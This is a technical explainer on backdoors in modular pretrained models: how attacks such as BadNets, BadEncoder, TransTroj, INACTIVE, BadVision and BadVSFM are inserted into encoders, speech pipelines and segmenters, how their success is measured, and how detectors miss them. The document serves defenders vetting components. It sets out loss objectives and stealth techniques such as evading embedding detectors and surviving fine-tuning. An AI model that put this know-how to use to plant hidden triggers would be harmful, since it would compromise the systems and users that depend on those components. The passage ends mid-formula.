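# Backdoors in modular pretrained models: how they are inserted, measured, detected and removed

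## Listing the parts of a modular model and who could have tampered with them

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, object, sound or word that an attacker chose in advance. The model works normally on all other inputs. Backdoors are a supply-chain problem because most organisations build AI systems from components, which are parts that someone else trained and published separately. They download the components and join them together, often with a little training of their own. Whoever joins the components is the adopter. An adopter usually has each component's weights (the numbers that training produced) but seldom has all the data used to train it. Nobody can work out what a model will do with every possible input by reading its millions of weights.

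Vetting therefore starts by listing the model's parts, who trained each one, and which will be deployed unchanged. These details differ a good deal between systems.

### A video segmenter and a speech model, taken apart

SAM 2, which Meta released in 2024, marks out an object in a video. The user clicks on the object, draws a box around it or supplies an outline, and the model returns a mask, the set of pixels in each frame that belong to the object. In *SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024), an image encoder turns each frame into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents it), and a prompt encoder does the same for the click, box or outline. A memory then adjusts the current frame's embedding using earlier frames and masks, so one click can be enough for a whole video. A mask decoder combines the adjusted embedding with the prompt's embedding to produce the mask.

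Meta trained all of this, though the image encoder started from Hiera, an existing network that had learned by reconstructing hidden patches of images. In a final round of training on longer clips, Meta froze the image encoder, keeping it unchanged while the other parts continued to learn. The release was unusually open and included the weights, the training code and the main video dataset under permissive licences. But about 15% of the training mix for the released model was licensed video that Meta held internally, so outsiders cannot inspect all the training data.

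The image encoder deserves the most suspicion because its output reaches almost every other part of the model. The decoder receives that output both through the memory, which stores a version of it, and through connections that bypass the memory. When a user tracks several objects at once, SAM 2 runs the decoder and memory separately for each object but uses the same frame embeddings for all of them.

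Adopters disagree about which parts to retrain. *Systematic Evaluation and Guidelines for Segment Anything Model in Surgical Video Analysis* (Yuan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared several choices on surgical footage. Retraining only the prompt encoder and mask decoder worked best on almost all the datasets. Retraining the image encoder as well lowered accuracy, possibly because there was too little surgical data for so large a network. *Biomedical SAM 2* (2024) instead froze the prompt encoder and fine-tuned the image encoder and mask decoder. *Towards Better Ultrasound Video Segmentation Foundation Model* (2025) retrained every part, but changed the image encoder more slowly than the rest to preserve what it had already learned. For the original SAM, which handles still images, *MedicoSAM* (2025) also covers a method that needs less computation because it updates only the mask decoder.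 These choices were based on accuracy and computational demands, not security. A hospital that followed the surgical study's best-performing approach would deploy a third-party image encoder without retraining it.

The speech model in *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025) is divided differently. It takes a recording and a written question, and answers in text with the transcript or the speaker's gender, age or emotion. Its audio encoder, WavLM Large, turns the recording into embeddings. A connector, here a small three-layer network, converts those embeddings into a form the language model can use. The language model, TinyLlama, then generates the answer from the converted embeddings and the question.

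Fortier's team trained the connector from scratch. They froze TinyLlama and customised it with LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that leave the original model unchanged. They fine-tuned the last 15 of the audio encoder's 24 layers and left the other nine exactly as published, a detail that would be lost if the work were described only as "fine-tuning the encoder". Fortier and colleagues also swapped in three other published encoders without redesigning the rest of the system. People build modular systems because components are interchangeable, but the team warns that this means a poisoned component can be swapped in too.

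### What the two basic scores measure

Suppose someone has planted a backdoor in a road-sign classifier that an adopter downloads. The trigger is a yellow sticker. The target, meaning the output the attacker wants when the trigger is present, is the label "speed limit".

The adopter tests the classifier on 1,000 ordinary photographs and it gets 940 right, so its clean performance is 94%. A reference model, a clean copy kept for comparison, gets 942. Someone who knows about the sticker then adds it to 200 photographs of stop signs, and the classifier labels 190 of them "speed limit". The attack success rate is 190 out of 200, or 95%. The reference model makes the same mistake on 4 of the 200 stickered photographs, or 2%, so ordinary error explains very little of the result. The 200 photographs must not include real speed-limit signs, or correct answers would count as attack successes.

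When a model outputs something other than labels, a successful attack has to be defined differently. Fortier and colleagues count an attack on transcription as successful only when the output matches the attacker's sentence exactly. They call their measure "attack effectiveness rate" because ASR, the usual abbreviation for attack success rate, also stands for automatic speech recognition. For a segmenter, the attacker's target can be an empty mask, which removes the object from the output. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses that target in its main experiments on SAM 2 and related models.

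### BadNets, and why a good benchmark score proves little

The adopter in the example saw 94% against an expected 94.2% and had no reason to worry. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) centres on this problem, and the phrase "model supply chain" in discussions of backdoors goes back to it. The paper considers one user who sends a network design to an outside trainer and gets weights back, and another who downloads a finished model and retrains it for a new task. The first user accepts the weights if accuracy on a private validation set reaches some threshold. An attacker therefore wants the model to reach that threshold on clean inputs and to change its output whenever the trigger is present, but the user's test measures only accuracy on clean inputs.

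Their experiments achieved both aims at once. On handwritten digits, a network without a backdoor misclassified 0.50% of clean images and a backdoored one misclassified 0.48%, while the backdoored network gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of triggered images. For American road signs, they backdoored three networks, each with a different trigger. These networks misclassified between 90% and 94% of triggered stop signs as speed limits. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. They concluded that validation alone is "not sufficient" because the validation set holds only clean images.

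In one of those three networks, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, while average accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. Comparing accuracy class by class with a reference model, where one exists, can therefore reveal a drop that the average mostly hides. But matching scores would not rule out a backdoor either. The network with this drop happened to have the highest attack success rate, and a more careful attacker could have discarded it and released another.

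A larger benchmark of the same kind does not help, because the attacker picks a trigger that ordinary inputs lack. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner where they put theirs was always dark in normal digits. The adopter cannot add the trigger to the test set without knowing what it is. In a newer system, Fortier and colleagues trained their whole speech pipeline on poisoned data, with a typewriter click as the trigger. It got 2.1% of words wrong on clean recordings, against 2.5% for the clean pipeline, so anyone choosing between the two by benchmark would have picked the backdoored one. The attack success rate was 99.2%.

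The last BadNets experiment tested whether a backdoor survives when a user retrains part of the model. The researchers kept the early layers of a backdoored network for American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network's accuracy on clean Swedish signs was 74.9%, compared with 72.7% for a network retrained from a clean original. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network. This effect was much weaker than in the other experiments, and the attacker could not control which extra mistakes the network made. Still, it was early evidence that retraining on a user's own clean data does not automatically remove a backdoor.

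Gu and colleagues then looked at how people obtained models in practice. The Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository for pretrained networks, listed 39 models. An attacker could edit the wiki page to point to a different file, break into the server that held the weights, or alter a download sent over an unencrypted connection. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, should expose the last two attacks. But 22 of the entries gave no hash, and one well-liked model had a hash that did not match its file. None of the 24 comments on that model mentioned the mismatch, and the researchers suspected that someone had forgotten to update the hash. The Zoo belongs to an earlier generation of tools, but hashes still have the same limits. A match shows that the adopter has the file the publisher listed, so it cannot reveal a backdoor that the publisher planted.

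### Who controls what

In *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, Shen, He and colleagues (2022) studied image encoders that learn without labels by reconstructing hidden patches. They divided the encoders' supply chain into three phases. In the pretraining phase, a developer trains the encoder on images that other people supplied. In the release phase, the developer posts the encoder on a public platform such as Hugging Face. In the downstream phase, an adopter adds a head, which is a small classifier for a specific task, on top of the encoder and trains the head.

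An attacker's access and knowledge depend on the phase. An attacker in the pretraining phase plants altered images on the internet for the developer to collect, and controls only a small fraction of the pretraining data. An attacker in the release phase can modify the whole encoder but knows nothing about the adopter's data or training schedule. An attacker in the downstream phase slips a few labelled examples into the adopter's training set and doesn't need to know anything about the encoder.

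Shen and colleagues achieved high success rates with attacks in all three phases. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the rates reached 98.89% for pretraining, 96.48% for release and 99.62% for downstream. These rates can't be used to rank the phases, because the pretraining attack used encoders trained on a 20-class subset of the data used for the others. The researchers had to strengthen an existing pretraining attack, which beat the clean model's rate by only 2.83 points. It was probably weak because pretraining hides most of each image and often the trigger with it. Release-phase success rates ranged from 66% to 99% across encoders and tasks. In the downstream phase, poisoning 50 images, 0.1% of the training set, was enough for an 89% success rate. An adopter who vets every download but trains on unvetted data is therefore still exposed to the easiest of the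 three attacks.

Within the release phase, *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) distinguishes a provider that backdoors its own encoder from an outsider who alters a clean one and republishes it. If an outsider altered the component, a clean original exists somewhere and can serve the adopter as a reference model, but if the provider is dishonest, there may be no clean copy.

Republishing an altered model is also hard to treat as suspicious, because honest people do it routinely. BioSAM-2, for example, is an altered SAM 2. The attacker Zhang and colleagues consider takes a public segmenter, fine-tunes it and publishes only the weights. Withholding the training videos doesn't look suspicious either, since privacy or ownership often prevents honest publishers from sharing theirs.

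The last two parts on the list are adapters and code. Fortier and colleagues exposed only the language-model end of their speech pipeline, which they customise through adapters, to poisoned data. Triggered recordings then produced the attacker's emotion label 57.1% of the time but never the attacker's transcript. This one system suggests that an attacker can insert a backdoor through an adapter, but that it works better for some outputs than others. In BadNets, the user designed the network, so the attacker had to hide the backdoor in its weights. An attacker who also supplies the model's code can write an architectural backdoor into the computation itself, and inspecting the weights may then reveal nothing.

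| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | What the adopter can still inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | A way to get altered samples into what the developer collects | Weights and behaviour; the data only if the developer publishes them |
| Training of a released component | Control of the training run, as provider or contractor | Weights, embeddings and outputs, perhaps with no clean copy for comparison |
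| Republication of someone else's component | A clean public component and somewhere to upload the altered one | All of the above, plus the original as a reference model |
| Adapter | The public base model and somewhere to publish an adapter for it | The adapter's weights, and the system's behaviour with and without it |
| Code shipped with the weights | A way to change the model definition or loading script | The code itself and the computation it defines |
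| The adopter's own training data | A way to add labelled samples | Every sample, label and training record |

### What to write down before testing

An adopter should make one entry for each component, including the small ones, before running any test.

- Source: who published it, where the file came from, and whose work it builds on. A clinic that starts from BioSAM-2 is relying on that team and on Meta.
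- Version: the exact release and size, with a hash computed from the downloaded file. "SAM 2" is too vague. Ravi's team report results for an improved release, SAM 2.1, under the plain name, and the image encoder comes in four sizes.
- File types: weights, configuration, code, and any conversion between formats. A converted file will not match the original's hash, so the original should be kept too.
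- Frozen parts, layer by layer.
- Retrained parts, with the data used, who supplied and labelled them, and who else could have added to them.

For the speech model, the last two items would look like this.

| Component | Stays as delivered | Changes, and on what data |
|---|---|---|
| Audio encoder (WavLM Large) | First 9 of 24 layers | Last 15 layers, on the adopter's labelled recordings |
| Connector | Nothing | All of it, from scratch, on the same recordings |
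| Language model (TinyLlama) | All of it | Nothing |
| LoRA adapters | Nothing | All of them, on the same recordings |

If the adopter does not know something, such as what data WavLM's publisher trained it on, the entry should say "unknown", because a blank is too easily mistaken later for a completed check. Testing should begin with the middle column, since the adopter's own training will not change anything in it.

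## Recognising a backdoor in a shared encoder

An image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, and the adopter's head turns that embedding into a label. An attacker who controls only the encoder must therefore plant the backdoor in the embeddings, so that any picture with the trigger produces the embedding of something else. The head then outputs the attacker's label, even though it works exactly as the adopter trained it.

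### How a head trained on clean data inherits the backdoor

In a simple example, an encoder produces embeddings of only two numbers, and a head uses them to choose between classes A and B. The head uses the first number as the score for A and the second as the score for B, then picks the class with the higher score. The adopter trained the head only on clean images.

The encoder maps a clean image of class A to (0.9, 0.1), which the head classifies as A. Adding the trigger moves the image's embedding to (0.1, 0.95), and the head outputs B, although its training data contained no triggers. That output is correct for the embedding, because the encoder also maps clean images of B close to (0.1, 0.95) and the adopter trained the head to label that region B. Checking the head's weights or training labels would not reveal the backdoor, because nobody tampered with either.

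Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers usually compare them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose an ordinary picture of B maps to (0.15, 0.9). The clean picture of A has a cosine similarity of 0.27 with the picture of B, and adding the trigger to A raises the similarity to 0.998. In a clean encoder, the trigger would barely change A's embedding, since a sticker in one corner changes little of what the picture shows.

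### BadEncoder's objective, term by term

Most later work follows the pattern of BadEncoder, which Jia and colleagues presented as the first backdoor attack on encoders that learn without labels. The attacker starts with a clean encoder, unlabelled images, a trigger and a reference input. The reference input is an ordinary picture of the target class, such as a photograph of a truck found online, and is different from the clean reference model.

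Call the clean encoder f and the attacker's altered copy f′. Let r be the reference input, x an unlabelled image, x ⊕ e the same image with the trigger, and s the cosine similarity. The attacker trains f′ to minimise

L = L0 + λ1·L1 + λ2·L2

where

- L0 = −(average of s(f′(x ⊕ e), f′(r)) over the unlabelled images)
- L1 = −s(f′(r), f(r))
- L2 = −(average of s(f′(x), f(x)) over the unlabelled images)

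Each term has a minus sign, so lowering the loss raises a similarity. The two λs weight the second and third terms.

L0 creates the backdoor by pulling the embeddings of triggered images to the embedding of the reference input. In the two-number example, it moves the embedding of the triggered picture of A to that of the picture of B.

L1 keeps the reference input's embedding where the clean encoder put it, so that the head still gives the output the attacker chose. L0 alone requires only that the triggered images and the reference input have similar embeddings, wherever those lie. If both drifted to (0.7, 0.5), their similarity would be perfect, but the head would classify both as A.

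L2 keeps the backdoored encoder's embeddings of clean images close to those of the clean encoder. This protects performance on clean images, which helps the attacker go unnoticed.

Jia's team removed the terms one at a time. They used an encoder trained on CIFAR10 and a head trained on STL10, another set of photographs in ten classes. With a clean encoder, the head scored 76.14%, and images with the trigger received the attacker's label 10.38% of the time.

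| Term removed | Clean performance | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| L0, triggered images to reference input | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| L1, reference input stays in place | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| L2, clean embeddings stay in place | 50.08% | 9.09% |

In the last row, removing L2 cost the head about a third of its accuracy, as expected, but surprisingly the attack also failed. The less accurate head misclassified the reference input, so triggered images that matched the reference input did not get the label the attacker wanted. With this design, an attacker has to preserve the encoder's ordinary quality to control the output. Poor clean performance would be a reason to reject an encoder, but it is not a sign of a working BadEncoder attack.

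Across six pairings of pretraining data and adopter's task, the attack success rate ranged from 95.04% to 99.73%. The baselines varied more. For SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, a clean encoder already gave the attacker's digit for 37.53% or 46.11% of triggered images, depending on the pretraining data, because the chosen digit happened to be the most common one. The attack still added more than 50 percentage points there, but the final rates alone overstate its effect.

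One altered encoder can also contain several backdoors. With a different trigger for each of three tasks, the attack success rates were 93.35% on German traffic signs and 100% on the other two tasks.

Jia and colleagues then inserted backdoors into two encoders in real use. On an encoder that Google had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, attack success rates were at least 98.93%. The second was the image encoder of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP can classify an image without a trained head by comparing the image's embedding with the embeddings of sentences such as "a photo of a truck" and picking the closest. Success rates with this method were at least 99.82%, so an adopter can inherit the backdoor without training anything.

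One of those CLIP results, the 100% attack success rate on house-number digits, means little because the classifier was too inaccurate to deploy even without the backdoor. With no trained head, clean CLIP recognised only 11.73% of the digits, close to guessing among ten, and already gave the attacker's digit for 53.55% of triggered images.

### Poisoned pretraining images against an altered encoder

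In BadEncoder, the attacker modifies the encoder directly. An attacker who can only add images to the pretraining data cannot set the training objective, and the data have no labels to falsify. Shen and colleagues compared both kinds of attack on encoders that learn by reconstructing hidden image patches. Their release-phase attack follows BadEncoder and trains the encoder to represent triggered images similarly to a reference image. Their pretraining attack adds the trigger only to images of the target class, aiming for the encoder to learn the trigger as part of that class's appearance.

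Hidden patches interfered with both attacks. To strengthen the pretraining attack, the researchers put several copies of the trigger on each picture so that some stayed visible. They used nine in their main experiments, though three gave a 95.97% attack success rate on CIFAR10. The release-phase attacker had to turn off the hiding while altering the encoder, because with it on, the attack success rate on STL10 was zero and clean performance fell to 47%. This is a minor obstacle, since the attacker can turn the hiding back on before publishing.

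The two attacks have similar headline rates, but they look less alike when those rates are compared with the clean encoder's rate for the same trigger. MAE and CAE are two encoder designs that reconstruct patches.

| Attack | Encoder | CIFAR10: backdoored / clean | STL10: backdoored / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered encoder | MAE | 96.48% / 10.00% | 99.18% / 10.00% |
| Poisoned pretraining data | MAE | 98.89% / 57.04% | 97.74% / 17.51% |
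| Altered encoder | CAE | 90.01% / 11.68% | 95.88% / 9.95% |
| Poisoned pretraining data | CAE | 51.95% / 34.54% | 15.66% / 12.53% |

More than half of the 98.89% would have occurred without any poisoning. The STL10 result for MAE is much better evidence that the pretraining attack can work, though the CAE results suggest that it often doesn't. The attack was also sensitive to the trigger's pattern. One pattern reached 62.74% on STL10 but 0% on CIFAR10, and a plain white square did worse than the clean encoder's baseline. An attacker who alters an encoder directly can test the result and try again before publishing it, whereas one who leaves pictures on the web for a developer to collect has to choose the pattern first.

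Poisoned pictures made up 4.5% of the 20-class pretraining set. If those classes were about equal in size, the attacker had to mark roughly nine in ten pictures of the target class. So for encoders of this kind, the evidence that altered releases pose a threat is considerably stronger than the evidence that poisoned pretraining data does.

### TransTroj and the adopter who fine-tunes everything

In BadEncoder's experiments, the adopter trained a head and left the encoder frozen. Many adopters instead fine-tune the whole model, which changes the embeddings. Their data contain no triggers, so the new training does nothing to maintain the link between the trigger and the target. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, designed the TransTroj attack for this case.

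One proposed attack uses a trigger that already resembles the target class before the encoder is modified. It requires the clean encoder to give a triggered image and a genuine image of the target class embeddings whose similarity exceeds a threshold. The backdoored encoder must do the same, with its own threshold.

The attack has two stages, one for each condition. The attacker first adjusts a faint pattern, spread over the whole picture, until the unaltered encoder places triggered pictures near the average embedding of ten target-class pictures. The attacker then alters the encoder to close the remaining gap, using an extra loss term to keep the embeddings of clean pictures where they were. In the two-number example, the pattern alone might move the picture of A from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.6), and the altered encoder would move it the rest of the way. When the adopter later fine-tunes on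 clean pictures of B, the training that keeps their embeddings close together should also keep the triggered pictures near them.

Wang and colleagues tried this on three encoders and six tasks, with 20 passes of full fine-tuning on the adopter's data. Attack success rates ranged from 91.47% to 100%. After the same fine-tuning, BadEncoder's success rate fell below 10% in 13 of the 18 combinations, but on a set of pet photographs it still reached 81.28% with one encoder and 75.14% with another. An adopter therefore cannot count on fine-tuning to remove even the older attack.

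The researchers recorded success rates after each pass of fine-tuning but not before it began, so it is unclear why BadEncoder had a success rate under 0.5% on every task with one of the encoders, a transformer called ViT-B/16. Fine-tuning may have erased that backdoor, or it may never have worked.

The second gap is in TransTroj's evaluation. Its trigger is designed to mislead the clean encoder, but the tables don't include the trigger's success rate on a clean encoder fine-tuned in the same way. Some of the effect may therefore not need a backdoor. The attack's success depends heavily on the choice of trigger. When the team substituted an ordinary patch and kept the rest of the attack the same, success on the Caltech 256 object set fell from 98.79% to 6.29%. Anyone judging a claim of this type should ask for the clean-encoder baseline. If the trigger already fools a clean encoder, every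 copy of that encoder has the weakness, and rejecting one suspicious download won't help.

### INACTIVE and triggers that people cannot see

BadEncoder's trigger was a white square in the corner of the image, which a person would spot. Attackers of ordinary classifiers had already developed subtler triggers, such as a slight warp or a photo filter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, tried several of these in BadEncoder and found that most stopped working. Over six pairings of pretraining data and task, the average attack success rate was 10.93% for the warp, and 25.90% and 21.46% for two Instagram filters.

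Their explanation is based on how such encoders learn. In contrastive learning, a common method, training makes altered copies of each picture by cropping it, shifting its colours or turning it grey, and rewards the encoder for giving the copies similar embeddings. The encoder therefore becomes insensitive to small changes like these, including a subtle trigger. The team proves a version of this for an ideal encoder that gives every altered copy of a picture the same embedding. If the trigger belongs to the same family of alterations, the triggered picture must have the same embedding as the original, so its embedding cannot move to the target's. Real encoders are not ideal, so the proof supports the explanation but does not settle it. The team also trained a classifier to separate warped pictures from ordinary altered copies by their embeddings, but it did this poorly.

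The INACTIVE attack is designed to find a trigger outside that family. A small network adds the trigger to each picture. It is trained to make the result differ from the altered copies in hue, saturation and brightness, while keeping it close to the original picture and its embedding close to that of the reference input. The encoder is trained on the three terms of BadEncoder's objective. The average attack success rate rose to 99.09%, and average clean performance was 73.10%, compared with 72.96% for clean encoders. On Google's ImageNet encoder, the average attack success rate was 98.66%.

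Zhang and colleagues measured the trigger's invisibility by comparing the triggered picture with the original. On SSIM, a similarity score that reaches 1 for identical pictures, INACTIVE scored 0.963 on CIFAR10 and BadEncoder's patch scored 0.836. An earlier attack did better than INACTIVE on one of the other measures. These scores are only indirect evidence of what a person would notice. For INACTIVE, Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which alterations the developer used in pretraining, which is realistic for a well-documented encoder and less so for others.

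### Encoders that work with text

MedCLIP is a medical model that matches chest X-rays with written findings. Pairs of images and reports are scarce in medicine, so its training also matches each X-ray with reports on other patients who have the same diagnosis. One wrong diagnosis label therefore matches an X-ray with many wrong reports. *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot study that exploited this weakness.

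In one attack on MedCLIP, the attacker downloads the model and alters it in two steps. The first, BadDist, keeps clean X-rays at their original embeddings and pushes triggered X-rays away from theirs. The second, BadMatch, fine-tunes the model on data that include a few triggered X-rays with flipped labels. These labels determine where the embeddings of triggered images end up. BadEncoder instead pulls the embeddings of triggered images towards that of a chosen picture.

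Jin and colleagues report a 99% attack success rate with 0.05% of the image-text data mismatched. That rate also depends on another step, BadDist, which requires control over the model's training, so the result does not show that mislabelling one record in 2,000 at a hospital is enough. The two test tasks, COVID and pneumonia, also have only two possible answers each, so guessing would give the attacker's answer about half the time.

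Image encoders are most widely reused today in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Developers of the LLaVA and MiniGPT models took published encoders and kept them frozen throughout training, the situation that suited BadEncoder. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) attacked this arrangement with BadVision, altering only the encoder and assuming no knowledge of the model that would use it.

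A vision-language model is harder to control with a backdoor than a classifier. To fool a classifier, the encoder only has to place a triggered picture somewhere in the target's region. A language model may describe colours, objects and background, so the triggered picture has to match the target in detail. The encoder also outputs more than 40,000 numbers, compared with about 512 in a typical classification set-up. Liu and Zhang tried two data-poisoning attacks on CLIP encoders and measured how close the encoders placed triggered pictures to the target picture. The largest gain in average similarity was from 0.232 to 0.265, far too little to control a description.

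BadVision, like TransTroj, first finds a faint pattern that brings the embeddings of images close to the target in the clean encoder, then alters the encoder. Because the embeddings start close to the target, the weights need to change less. BadVision also trains the encoder to respond to other small disturbances as the clean one would. This makes the backdoor harder to find with encoder scanners, which search for any small pattern that makes embeddings cluster.

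Liu and Zhang report attack success rates above 99% on two types of encoder, and a 77.6% relative error in visual understanding across eight benchmarks. Earlier backdoors in vision-language models mostly inserted a fixed sentence into the reply. With Liu and Zhang's backdoor, the language model fluently describes the attacker's picture and can answer further questions about it, so there is no odd phrase for a user to notice. Many of the earlier attacks also changed the connector or the language model and did not transfer even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA, whereas a backdoor in the encoder carries over to any model that uses that encoder.

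### When the backdoor works in the adopter's system

A classification head can output only the classes in its task. The TransTroj paper calls its attack task-agnostic, meaning that it works on any task that includes the target class. The paper tested sunflowers, leopards and kangaroos, all of which appear in three different datasets, and success rates were between 97.24% and 100%. If an adopter's task has no sunflowers, a triggered picture may still get a wrong label, but the attacker can't choose which one. Someone vetting an encoder can't rely on this limit, because they don't know the target. Vision-language models largely remove it, since they have no fixed list of classes and can describe whatever the target picture shows.

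A backdoor can fail even when the task includes the target class, if the adopter's head misclassifies the reference input. Jia and colleagues tried three truck photographs. One gave a 99.73% success rate, but the others gave 11.64% and 0.23% because the head did not classify them as trucks. Wang's team had the same problem with a single picture of a dog, which gave 6.43%. Attackers can easily avoid this by using several reference inputs. Using all three trucks together gave 99.24%, and TransTroj averages ten pictures for the same reason. A reported failure with one reference input is therefore weak evidence that an encoder or a task is safe.

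The attacker's choice of unlabelled images matters less than one might expect. Jia's team inserted a backdoor into a CIFAR10 encoder using, in turn, part of its pretraining data, similar images outside that data, and photographs of food.

| Adopter's task | Part of the pretraining data | Similar images | Food photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 98.19% | 97.52% | 93.27% |
| House-number digits | 98.30% | 98.06% | 84.80% |
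| STL10 photographs | 99.55% | 99.43% | 98.15% |

The attack succeeds less often when the attacker's images poorly match the pretraining data, especially on digits, but none of these success rates is low enough for an adopter to feel reassured. The researchers had no access to CLIP's pretraining data, yet their attack on CLIP using CIFAR10's small photographs had success rates above 99%. Withholding the pretraining data does not stop this kind of attack, and it makes the encoder harder for outsiders to check.

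BadEncoder, the older design, is reliable when the encoder stays frozen but erratic when it is fine-tuned, while TransTroj held up under the fine-tuning its designers tried. With CLIP, TransTroj's attack success rate was 100% on three tasks when the encoder stayed frozen and at least 98.85% after full fine-tuning. Anyone who freezes a third-party encoder should assume that any backdoor in it is still there. Segmentation models are a partial exception, because their decoders also respond to a click or a box, and BadVSFM, the attack on SAM 2 and similar models, trains the encoder and decoder in stages.

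### The signs each design leaves

Most of these attacks include some version of L2, the term that keeps clean embeddings nearly unchanged. The attacker has therefore prepared for a test that compares a suspect encoder with a clean original on ordinary pictures. A small difference doesn't show that the suspect encoder is clean, though a large one needs explaining. The encoder's response to triggered pictures reveals the backdoor, and the designs differ in how much of that response they hide.

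| Attack | Sign it leaves | Sign it suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | A visible patch, and unrelated triggered pictures bunched around one embedding | Loss of clean performance |
| Poisoned pretraining data | Repeated patches on one class of training picture | Any mismatch with the publisher's file |
| TransTroj | Triggered pictures among those of one class, whatever they show | The visible patch, and the backdoor's decay under fine-tuning |
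| INACTIVE | A large change in embedding after a tiny change in the picture | The visible patch, and abnormal embeddings of triggered pictures |
| MedCLIP pilot | Triggered X-rays far from where the original model puts them | Movement of clean X-rays, and an obvious trigger |
| BadVision | The same false scene described for unrelated pictures | The visible patch, large weight changes, and sensitivity to other disturbances |

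Bunched embeddings are a strong sign of a backdoor, but not every attack produces them. Zhang and colleagues ran Beatrix, a detector that looks for inputs with abnormal embeddings, on 500 triggered and 500 clean pictures. With a CIFAR10 encoder, it caught 499 of the pictures triggered by the BadEncoder attack and wrongly flagged 24 clean ones, but it caught none of those triggered by the INACTIVE attack. With an STL10 encoder, it caught 458 of BadEncoder's pictures and 5 of INACTIVE's. Beatrix's measured performance therefore depends heavily on which attack is used to test it.

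When an attacker has poisoned the pretraining data, the best evidence of the backdoor is in that data. Shen and colleagues scored pretraining images by how unusual their embeddings were, and poisoned images scored 7.51, against 4.31 for clean ones. But only someone who holds the pretraining images can run this check, and it can't detect a backdoor that was inserted by altering the encoder after training.

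The trigger in the MedCLIP pilot is a white square at the bottom centre of the X-ray. It is hard to see because it follows the outline of the chest, and because X-rays often contain small bright or dark blocks. A reviewer therefore has less reason to question it than a white square on a photograph of a truck.

Accuracy on clean inputs can still hint at a backdoor, but it may rise rather than fall. TransTroj lowered one encoder's accuracy on pet photographs by 3.5 points, from 92.75% to 89.26%, while most of its other changes were under one point. In BadEncoder's main experiments, the backdoored encoders were 8.5 to 10.8 points more accurate than the clean ones on house-number digits in all six comparisons. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training happened to improve the encoder's handling of those cluttered pictures. The gain was smaller in some other set-ups, and with CLIP there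 was a slight loss. But in those six comparisons, an adopter checking only for a loss of accuracy would have judged the backdoored encoder to be the better one.

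## Recognising a backdoor trained in stages across an encoder and a decoder

A segmentation model's decoder receives a prompt, such as a click on the object, which helps it find the right mask even when the image contains a trigger. Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that ordinary poisoning barely worked on SAM 2. Their attack, BadVSFM, published in December 2025, alters the image encoder first and then the mask decoder.

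### Why ordinary poisoning nearly failed

The team began with the BadNets method. They put a coloured patch on 5% of the training frames, paired those frames with an empty mask and trained SAM 2 in the usual way. They tested the model on DAVIS, a public collection of 150 annotated videos. With a click as the prompt, the attack success rate was 3.5%. A clean SAM 2 scored 2.1%, so the poisoning added 1.4 percentage points. With a box or an outline as the prompt, the rate was zero.

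Three other triggers (a blended texture, a slight warp and a change to the image's low frequencies) had success rates of at most 4.0%. With the same four triggers, BadVSFM had success rates between 64.9% and 95.3% with a click. The total number of passes through the training data was the same, so the difference must come largely from how BadVSFM trains the model.

To look for an explanation, the researchers compared the image encoder's gradients on pairs of frames, one clean and one triggered, using cosine similarity. The gradient for a training example gives the change to every weight that would reduce the error on that example. The sign of the similarity shows whether a small change to the encoder that reduces the error on one frame also reduces it on the other (positive) or increases it (negative).

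Under BadNets-style training, the mean and median similarity were between about 0.26 and 0.29, and only 4.8% of pairs were negative. Under BadVSFM, both were −0.214, and 95.2% of pairs were negative. The team also mapped which parts of a frame the encoder weighted most heavily. These maps looked almost the same with and without the patch after BadNets-style training, but peaked sharply on the patch after BadVSFM.

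These measurements are good evidence that ordinary poisoning left the encoder processing triggered and clean frames in much the same way, but they do not prove that aligned gradients caused the attack to fail. BadVSFM trains the encoder to separate the two kinds of frame, so opposed gradients are expected whether or not they help the attack succeed. The comparison also changes the whole training method at once and uses only one trigger on one dataset. A proper causal test would change only the gradient alignment and check whether the attack then worked.

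It is also unclear how far the failure extends beyond these triggers. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) describes BadSeg-SAM, an attack on the Segment Anything Model that first optimises its trigger on a surrogate model that stands in for the victim. All three versions of the attack had high success rates on the LabPicsV1 image set. These results don't contradict the BadVSFM experiments, which used a different model, data and attack goals. But the failure of four ready-made triggers on SAM 2 doesn't show that promptable segmenters resist poisoning in general.

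### What each stage trains

Each of BadVSFM's two stages has a loss with one term for the attack and one for clean behaviour. As before, f is the clean encoder, f′ the attacker's copy, x a clean frame and x ⊕ e the same frame with the trigger. Let g be the reference model's mask decoder, g′ the attacker's copy, h(p) the embedding of a prompt p, and T the target mask.

The encoder stage changes only f′, to minimise

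E = E_attack + λ1·E_clean

where

- E_attack is low when triggered frames have embeddings of their own, apart from those of clean frames
- E_clean = the average distance between f′(x) and f(x) over the clean frames

The decoder stage then freezes the encoder and changes only g′, to minimise

D = D_attack + λ2·D_clean

where

- D_attack = the average error between g′(f′(x ⊕ e), h(p)) and T, over triggered frames and prompts
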